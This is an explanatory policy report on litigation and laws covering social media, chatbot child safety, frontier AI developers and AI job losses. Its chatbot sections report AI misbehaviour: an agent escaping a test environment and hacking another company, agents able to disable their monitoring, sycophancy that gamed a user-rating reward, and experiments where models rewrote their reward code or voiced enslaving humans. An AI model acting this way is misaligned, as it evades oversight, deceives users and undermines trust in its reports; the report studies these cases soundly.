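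The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Both companies have contested it further, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. In August a federal appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's and TikTok's claim that Section 230 made them immune from thousands of similar lawsuits, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). That ruling came in separate federal litigation, so a California appeals court could still reverse Kaley's verdict.

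No other young plaintiff's case in Los Angeles had reached a verdict by early November. The next two plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, as did the first school district. A second trial began in late October with two teenagers as plaintiffs, but Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta settled with both, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2. Companies can keep settling individual cases to avoid more verdicts, which compensates those plaintiffs but leaves open how the law treats addictive design.

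### What the states won from Meta

The largest change so far came from state governments. On August 26, little more than a week into a federal trial over harm to children, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17.1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing. The terms, set out in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), include:

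- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours, and no visible counts of likes;
- an optional feed that does not use personal data to choose posts;
- checks to identify teenagers and children under 13;
- an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and data.

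These are real changes to the product, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports criticism that the deal does not address infinite scroll and relies too heavily on parents while the default algorithm stays in place. Teenagers have to choose the alternative feed. Most of the auditor's recommendations are non-binding, and the public probably won't see the auditor's data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, said in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more was needed to deal with the underlying data practices. The payments are spread over ten years, so even if Meta pays the full amount, it will pay an average of less than 3% of its 2025 profit each year.

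About $5 billion of the total depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block lengthens. This is a sensible way to handle competition, because a company that restricts its own product may lose teenagers to a rival. It also lets Meta use the states to pressure its competitors to accept the same rules.

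A settlement can go further than a statute because the company agrees to it. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital* (Jackson, 2026) reports critics' concern that some of these terms would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. New Mexico, which was not part of the settlement, sought a court order. It sued in December 2023, and the state's First Judicial District Court (2026) issued its judgment in August 2026. Together with an earlier jury penalty, the judgment left Meta owing $942 million for harms to children, less than six days' profit. According to Education Week (2026), the changes the judge ordered apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

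In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a separate, much larger penalty of $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy and content moderation. Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026) links the case to the 2018 scandal. Meta plans to appeal this penalty too. If the penalty stands, Meta will pay about five months' profit, more than eight years after the public learned of the breach.

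### How far the comparison with AI holds

The politics of social media and AI chatbots look much the same. Molly Russell's death gave British campaigners a case that any legislator could understand, as Adam Raine's later did for critics of chatbots. Protecting children draws support from both parties, and opposing it is awkward. In both fields, legislators have found it easier to forbid an image or an account than to regulate how a company builds its product. The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act failed twice in the House, while narrower measures passed.

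Delay is the more worrying similarity. If work on a frontier-model law began today and took as long as Britain's child-safety duties, the law would take effect in 2034, about seven years after the date Lifland and colleagues forecast for fully automated AI research. Such delay isn't inevitable, since Australia's debate took only a week, but the quick laws have mostly been simple.

Courts also had time to learn about social media's harms. Millions of people used the products, some were hurt, and researchers, whistleblowers and lawyers gathered evidence over years. A frontier model might cause a catastrophe without smaller injuries coming first, and it might never have been on sale. Kaley could sue because she had used Instagram, but nobody outside the company uses an internal model, so nobody has an injury to bring to a jury until something goes wrong. The Digital Services Act has a similar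 limit, because its strictest duties begin at 45 million users and an internal model might have only a few hundred.

In other ways, frontier AI should be easier to regulate than social media. Australia's ban requires companies to estimate the ages of millions of people, many of whom want to fool them. By contrast, only a few companies train frontier models, and inspectors can find their data centers and count the chips. This advantage shrinks once someone steals or publishes the weights, or if training a dangerous model becomes cheap. Free-speech law may also be less of a barrier, because requiring companies to protect model weights from theft has little to do with what anyone may say, while a rule on feeds affects which posts people see.

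Internal documents were crucial in the social media cases, and the public learned of them because a whistleblower leaked some and lawyers obtained others through lawsuits. When a model hasn't been released, there are no plaintiffs to demand its test results, so disclosure duties and whistleblower protections matter more for frontier developers than they did for Meta.

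## Child-safety laws for chatbots

The lawyers who sued Meta and YouTube argued that addictive design is a product defect. Parents and state attorneys general now make the same argument about chatbots, while legislators are writing rules for the companies that offer them and trying to bar minors from using some of them. Most of these measures regulate the chatbot service, but a few of the lawsuits ask courts to control how frontier developers train and test their models.

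### The harms alleged

The most serious allegation is that chatbots encourage suicide. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their 16-year-old son and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son grew attached to one of them and killed himself. Parents also object to sexual content. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

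Dependence is harder to define. A companion chatbot is one that can keep up a personal relationship with its user, but people use general assistants this way too. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI blames ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default and lets the chatbot bring up what a user told it weeks earlier.

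OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week.

The figure shows how many people a small change in ChatGPT's behaviour could help or hurt. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people in crisis talk to whatever is available.

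### California's SB 243 and other state laws

SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that offer companion chatbots in California. An operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
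- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on how often it referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require age checks, so an operator that doesn't know a user's age owes that user only the general duties.

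Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation. A developer would have had to know what its model could do before offering it, which comes much closer to regulating the model itself. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right given the technology of 2025, because no developer could guarantee that a general chatbot would never encourage either.

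Other states have kept passing laws without waiting for Congress, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described in June. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that, like California's, require disclosures, self-harm protocols and extra protection for minors. Washington's law also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors talking. Nebraska's attorney general has sued OpenAI under a broader law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

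### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Companies would have to verify every user's age, and asking for a birth date would not be enough. Chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide, with fines of up to $100,000.

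Congress had apparently not passed the GUARD Act by early December 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on an AI bill. That bill may not have been the GUARD Act, because the senators also sponsor a separate bill on advanced AI.

It competes with many other bills. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control. A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would let minors use companion chatbots but forbid romantic interactions and encouragement of self-harm, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*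 (2026).

Nearly everyone in Congress wants a child-safety law, but the House and Senate still can't agree on one. The House passed a package of child-safety measures by a large majority in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The committee unanimously approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

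### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Grok scandal exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which might not cover a chatbot used in private, even by a child. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap by making chatbot providers meet the Act's duties on illegal content. *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June the government was planning social media restrictions for under-16s that would extend to chatbots.

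It is unclear whether the new chatbot duties were in force by early December. According to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), the Act should be fully in effect by mid-2027. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in November, when it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on companion chatbots.

### The suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, personally liable. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that the state relies on Raine's death and on a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal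 investigation over the shooting. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states eleven days after Florida sued.

Florida wants damages, an end to the practices it describes, and parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. It also seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The complaint puts the number of Floridian users under 13 in the tens of thousands. If a court counted one violation for each of 50,000 children, the maximum would be

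50,000 × $10,000 = $500 million,

or less than 0.1% of the $850 billion at which the complaint says investors value OpenAI. A court could count violations quite differently, for instance by conversation.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on October 14. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that these suits rest mainly on consumer-protection law, which forbids companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. The states therefore don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because the main question is whether OpenAI told the truth about safety. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta.

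OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversation. All the incidents in the suits may predate that version, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until they did.

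Dozens of private suits make similar claims, some on behalf of adults. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, alleges in an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and released it without a warning. He and Michael Lines, who sued in June 2026 (*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*), want damages and a court order requiring safeguards to protect other users. OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case, saying that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

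None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict against OpenAI. Garcia's case against Character.AI gives some idea of how judges may treat them. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

### From harmed teenagers to escaped agents

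The October suits also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked into other companies. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Reuters, as quoted by Newsroom America, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would restrict research inside the company, even if consumers never used the results. But a judge may find it a strange remedy for misleading advertising, and there is no accepted test for showing that a model is aligned.

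California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over how it develops its models, but did not include child safety in the suit. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta argues that developing such models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports.

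Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five frontier developers over similar incidents. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped in July and that OpenAI took days to notice. The groups want the companies to freeze their models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). One plaintiff, Heat Initiative, is best known for campaigning for children's safety online.

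The table applies the five questions to the main measures.

| Measure | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Before release? | Internal deployment? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | A chatbot that can sustain a human-like relationship | Operator of the service | Only the self-harm protocol | No; exempts bots used only for internal research | At least $1,000 per violation |
| GUARD Act (bill) | An AI companion or chatbot, and the user's age | Whoever offers it | Only the age checks | No | Up to $100,000 per offence |
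| Online Safety Act, extended to chatbots | A service with British users | Provider of the service | Risk assessment | No | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Suits by eight states | Harm to consumers and false claims about safety | OpenAI | Yes, if courts restrict self-improving models | Yes, on the same condition | Penalties and court orders |
| California's suit | Unsafe development | OpenAI | Yes, if the state wins | Yes, if the state wins | Lost profits and a court order |

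The statutes and bills regulate the service around a model. A company can check ages, display reminders and refer suicidal users to a helpline while another customer uses the same model to find software flaws. The duty may not fall on the frontier developer, because a start-up that pays to use a developer's model and gives it a personality is the operator under SB 243.

### Whether liability makes developers test and delay

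Liability could affect how AI is developed even without a court order. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to one day before a Google release, and cut testing from months to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. The Florida Attorney General argues that a safer design was available, which included listening to the company's scientists on safety testing and keeping its safety research teams. If courts accept this argument, rushed testing becomes part of what makes a product defective, and developers have a financial reason to delay a launch until they have tested the model properly.

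Companies have changed their products since the lawsuits began. In October 2025, a day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. OpenAI added parental controls a month after the Raines sued. It planned to allow erotic conversations for adults from December 2025, but postponed the feature and then shelved it in March 2026. The timing suggests that legal pressure contributed to these decisions, though bad publicity and worried investors would have pushed companies in the same direction.

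Withdrawn models are weaker evidence. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days because users missed its warmth, and retired it in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have hastened the decision, but low use is enough to explain it. None of these changes delayed a more capable model. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 did affect its most capable models, but it followed a containment failure.

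Lawsuits can also discourage openness. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and Florida quotes that warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. California likewise cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to test less or write less down. Laws that require testing and publication would reduce this problem, because failing to test or publish would also break the law.

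### Whether a kinder chatbot is a better-aligned one

Liability may make developers train chatbots to treat distressed users well, but people disagree about whether that helps prevent loss of control. Those who think it does point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned to raise a proxy score, like the boat-racing agent that circled for points. Fixing sycophancy, they argue, gives a developer practice on a real case of misalignment.

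Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, though the experiment showed this only for harmful behaviour.

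In a more directly relevant experiment in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery of a user's political views. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary training in harmless behaviour, the kind most like teaching a chatbot to be careful with vulnerable users, did not prevent it either.

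OpenAI's record also gives reason for doubt. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Nine months later, one of its agents broke into Hugging Face. These were different models doing different work, so this doesn't show that the earlier training was useless. But good conduct in conversation clearly did not guarantee good conduct in an agent with tools. A model can also learn what testers want to see in a conversation about suicide without becoming more honest when writing code.

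How a developer fixes the problem probably matters most. Removing a reward for flattery changes what the model learns, and the benefit could extend to other tasks. A separate filter that detects suicidal messages and displays a helpline number does not change the model. A court concerned only with teenagers' safety would have little reason to prefer the change in training over the filter.

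## Policies against AI job losses

Workers who suspect that AI cost them a job can rarely prove it, and economists still disagree about how many such workers there are. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* reviewed the American evidence in mid-2026. Unemployment had stayed at 4.3% for three months, so there was no general jobs crisis. But a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, using payroll records of 4.6 million workers, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Across all ages, exposed jobs shrank by only 0.2% in a year, while the least exposed grew by 0.1%. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes much of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on AI economics, adds that remote work and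 exposure to AI are highly correlated, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Executives also have a motive to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors may reward them for it. AI is probably reducing junior hiring in some white-collar work, but nobody has established by how much.

Legislators have proposed policies ranging from counting layoffs to taking half the shares of AI companies. Most of these policies apply to employers, and only the taxes and share plans apply directly to frontier developers.

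### Making employers report AI layoffs

In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large employers and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs caused by AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). The public data would also cover hiring, retraining and unfilled roles (National Law Review, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). If Brynjolfsson's team is right, the data on unfilled roles matter most, because layoff figures would miss companies that stop recruiting graduates. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Neither version appears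 to have become law by early December.

State and federal laws known as WARN Acts require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none blamed automation. Either AI caused no mass layoffs in New York or employers did not admit to any. The question is not in the statute, so employers may think answering it is optional.

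Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required layoff notices to disclose whether the cuts are related to AI or another technological change (Law and the Workplace, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). Employers still judge for themselves what counts as related. An economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* doubted that anyone could sort layoffs by cause and said "we might never know".

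Other states are considering laws that would also delay layoffs. New Jersey's bill would require 90 days' notice when AI displaces more than 25 workers, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. A New York bill would give affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. Both bills were pending when these sources were published.

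None of this restricts AI itself, but reporting could still help safety in one way. If a publicly traded frontier developer had to disclose research jobs it left unfilled because of AI, outsiders would have weak evidence that its models were taking over research.

### Retraining, wage insurance and hiring subsidies

Retraining is the least controversial form of help. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal for a tax credit covering 30% of a company's spending on AI training for staff, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would study rapid retraining for workers whom AI displaces. The tax credit might well increase sales of AI, because it pays companies to teach people to use it.

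Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If someone goes from $80,000 a year to $50,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays $15,000 a year for a limited time. Platformer reported that the large AI companies announced a $500 million effort in mid-2026 that will test wage insurance, among other ideas. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an interview with ChinaTalk that financial compensation worked reasonably well for displaced steelworkers near retirement but does much less for a 23-year-old who never got a first job.

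Leicht therefore favours subsidising junior hiring through the tax code to make graduates worth hiring again. Firms hire graduates partly because people who do routine work now become useful managers in five to eight years. If AI agents do the routine work more cheaply, each firm has a reason to skip a round of hiring and rely on other firms to train future managers. If every firm does this, no future managers will be trained.

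Congress does not appear to be considering a bill for such a subsidy. The nearest American precedent is the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, which Congress authorised through the end of 2025. It gave employers up to $2,400 for most eligible hires from groups such as the long-term unemployed. Leicht calls a subsidy for junior jobs only "tentatively the least bad" option, because it could preserve jobs that no longer make sense. The subsidy would not affect frontier developers' research, and a firm that kept its graduates might buy more AI for them to supervise.

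### Reserving work for people

Some laws forbid AI from replacing people in particular occupations. Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, though they can use AI for paperwork, and violators can be fined up to $10,000. California's legislature twice passed bills to keep human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

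Federal proposals mostly protect human judgment rather than jobs. Sen. Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* includes the No Robot Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying primarily on automated systems to hire, fire or promote. It also includes the Right to Override Act, which would protect health workers who disagree with an AI recommendation. The agenda covers workers, children, civil rights, healthcare, data centers and taxes, but it contains no safety duties for developers based on their models' capabilities.

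Unions have won stronger limits by contract. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year agreement in February 2025 that rules out full automation of port terminals and lets employers introduce other technology on terms that protect jobs. It runs until September 2030. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. New York nurses won AI safeguards more recently.

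Leicht expects many professions to seek legal protection and doubts it will last. A state can reserve legal advice for lawyers, but clients can ask a chatbot that describes its answer as something other than legal advice. If the state stops that too, they can use an open-weight model. Accountants have the same problem once any model can process a spreadsheet. Protection probably lasts longer for work at a physical site, such as a port, where an inspector can see who is doing it.

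Leicht also warns against copying Germany, where strong job security suited carmakers that gradually improved the same product. When electric cars arrived, the carmakers struggled to move people into new work. Protected workers can also still lose their jobs if their firm fails.

### Taxes on tokens and AI revenue

The most developed tax proposal is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced on August 6, 2026. A token is the small unit of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies generally charge business customers by the token. According to Osmonbekov, a large AI company would pay the higher of two amounts:

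- 2% of the value of its tokens;
- 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies.

Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise as unemployment rises. Taxing the higher amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says that a company deploying an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would have to decide when a company had done that. When New York asked employers the same question, they all left the box empty.

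The House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to two committees. Like every other bill in this Congress, it will lapse in early January unless it passes before then.

Casar argues that the tax system favours replacing people with AI. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and no such tax on AI. If AI that did the same work also cost $60,000, a 3% tax on it would add $1,800 and make up about two-fifths of the difference in tax. But if the AI cost $6,000, the tax would add only $180, and hardly any employer would keep a worker to avoid that. The tax would affect decisions mainly where people and AI cost nearly the same.

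Other proposals use different tax bases. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers consume, and Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to how data centers are taxed. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested that the government could take 3% of revenue from model use, although this would be against his economic interest.

### Public shares in AI companies

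U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public a half stake in companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company that develops or sells models counts as providing AI services if training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50%. The government could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care. The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on June 18, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action.

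Three parts of the bill could affect frontier development far more than a small sales tax would.

The government would receive a free share for every share a company issued later. To raise $10 billion from an investor, a company would have to issue about $20 billion in shares, half of them to the Treasury. That would make selling shares a very expensive way to pay for data centers and training runs.

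Companies would also have to separate their AI operations from all other business within 90 days. Google could then no longer pay for AI research with its advertising profits.

Finally, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. These directors would pursue goals that include worker welfare and public safety, even when doing so reduced profit. They could ask about an unreleased model and press the company to delay using it. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. A company worried about competitors would most need its rivals to slow down too, and the commission might be unable to make that happen.

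Weaker versions have some unexpected supporters. President Trump said in June that it would be "a beautiful thing" to make the public partners in AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026). Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). No agreement on such stakes appears to have followed.

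Leicht thinks government stakes in AI developers are a horrible idea, because a government that depends on the developers' profits has a reason to write rules in their favour. The danger seems greatest with a small, non-voting stake, which would give officials a financial interest in fast growth but no new power to slow it.

### How a jobs policy could slow frontier development

Such policies can slow the training of better models by a few routes, all of which run through money or customers.

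The strongest effect is probably lower expected revenue, which reduces investment. Developers pay for chips and training long before they earn the money back from customers. Investors accept the wait because they expect businesses to shift some of their wage spending to AI. Broad bans on replacing workers would shrink that market. The House bill's tax could also reduce investment more than one would expect from its starting rate, because the rate would be highest when AI does a large share of paid work, which is the future investors are counting on.

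Slower adoption would reduce revenue sooner. It would also leave developers with idle chips, some of which they could use for research. Slower adoption might therefore affect frontier models much less than it affects sales.

The last route is data. Customers' conversations and complaints show a developer where its model fails, so a developer with fewer customers would find fewer of those failures. This seems the weakest route, because developers can also train models without customer data, on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check.

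Most of these policies do not cover automated AI research. A frontier developer that replaces junior researchers with a model displaces very few people relative to the whole economy, and those researchers generally have no union contract or licensing law protecting them. If the company just hires fewer people, it files no layoff notice. If a tax applies only to tokens a company sells, the tokens its own researchers use are not taxed. The House bill might cover some sales between affiliated companies, but Casar's office describes a tax based on tokens sold and revenue from AI products, and a company's use of its own model for its own research involves neither.

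### A 5% tax on an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in annual revenue. It spends $60 billion on research and training and $30 billion on serving customers, which leaves a profit of $10 billion before income tax. The government takes 5% of sales, or $5 billion at current prices. Suppose also that the company's own staff use its models for work that would have cost an outside customer $20 billion. Taxing internal use as well would add

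0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion.

| Who bears the tax | Tax on sales only | Tax on internal use too |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, who buy as much as before | Prices rise 5.3%; research stays at $60 billion | Prices rise 6.3%; research stays at $60 billion |
| Owners | Profit falls to $5 billion; research stays at $60 billion | Profit falls to $4 billion; research stays at $60 billion |
| The research budget | Research falls to $55 billion, or by 8.3% | Research falls to $54 billion, or by 10% |

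Customers would probably buy a little less at higher prices. If they still spent $100 billion, they would get 5% less for it, and the company would keep $95 billion after tax and save $1.5 billion on serving them. It would still have to take the remaining $3.5 billion out of profit or research.

Only the policy in the bottom row slows research directly, and its effect is small. If progress were proportional to spending, work that used to take 12 months would take 12 × 60/55, or about 13 months. That one-month delay is less than a third of the time METR found it takes for models' time horizons to double. The delay may be even shorter, because a company would cut its least promising projects first.

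Owners and investors might accept a lower profit rather than fall behind a competitor. A company with no profit would have less choice, and a high enough tax could stop it from raising money.

The tax on internal use is only $1 billion, but it would grow as AI took over research. If internal use reached the same value as sales, the total tax would be $10 billion, a sixth of the original research budget. A tax on sales alone would slightly favour internal deployment when chips are scarce, because an hour of computing sold to a customer would earn 5% less than before, while an hour spent on the company's own research would be worth just as much. Taxing internal use would remove that advantage, though officials would have to set a price for tokens that the company doesn't sell.

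### Corporate income tax or a token tax

Leicht agrees that the tax system should not favour AI over workers, and that governments will need money if wages shrink. Many economists share the concern about revenue. Personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue across the rich countries of the OECD, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood warn that AI able to do nearly all valuable work could erode revenue from taxes on both wages and consumption.

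But Leicht would raise the money through corporate income tax. The tax already exists, and governments have experience negotiating a minimum rate across borders. It also taxes profits wherever they arise, whether at AI developers, chip designers or the businesses that use AI. A token tax falls most heavily on the businesses that adopt AI most ambitiously, including those that keep all their staff and use AI to make them more productive. Leicht cares about the balance between people and AI inside each firm, and a token tax does not depend on how many people a firm employs.

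Casar has replied to the economists who prefer corporate taxes. In a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said that corporate profits may have little to do with AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow as companies used more AI. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he adds that his tax would raise money even if employers fired people before AI companies made a profit. Raising the imaginary developer's corporate tax rate by five percentage points would collect $0.5 billion, a tenth of what the sales tax collects. Leicht could answer that a corporate tax would also collect from thousands of other companies.

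Their deeper disagreement is about how fast companies should adopt AI. Casar writes that slower adoption by big companies is "a feature as much as a bug", because it gives workers time to adapt. Leicht thinks firms that adopt too slowly will lose to competitors and then lay everyone off. Both could be right about different firms, since a delay that is safe for a hospital with few competitors may put a software company out of business.

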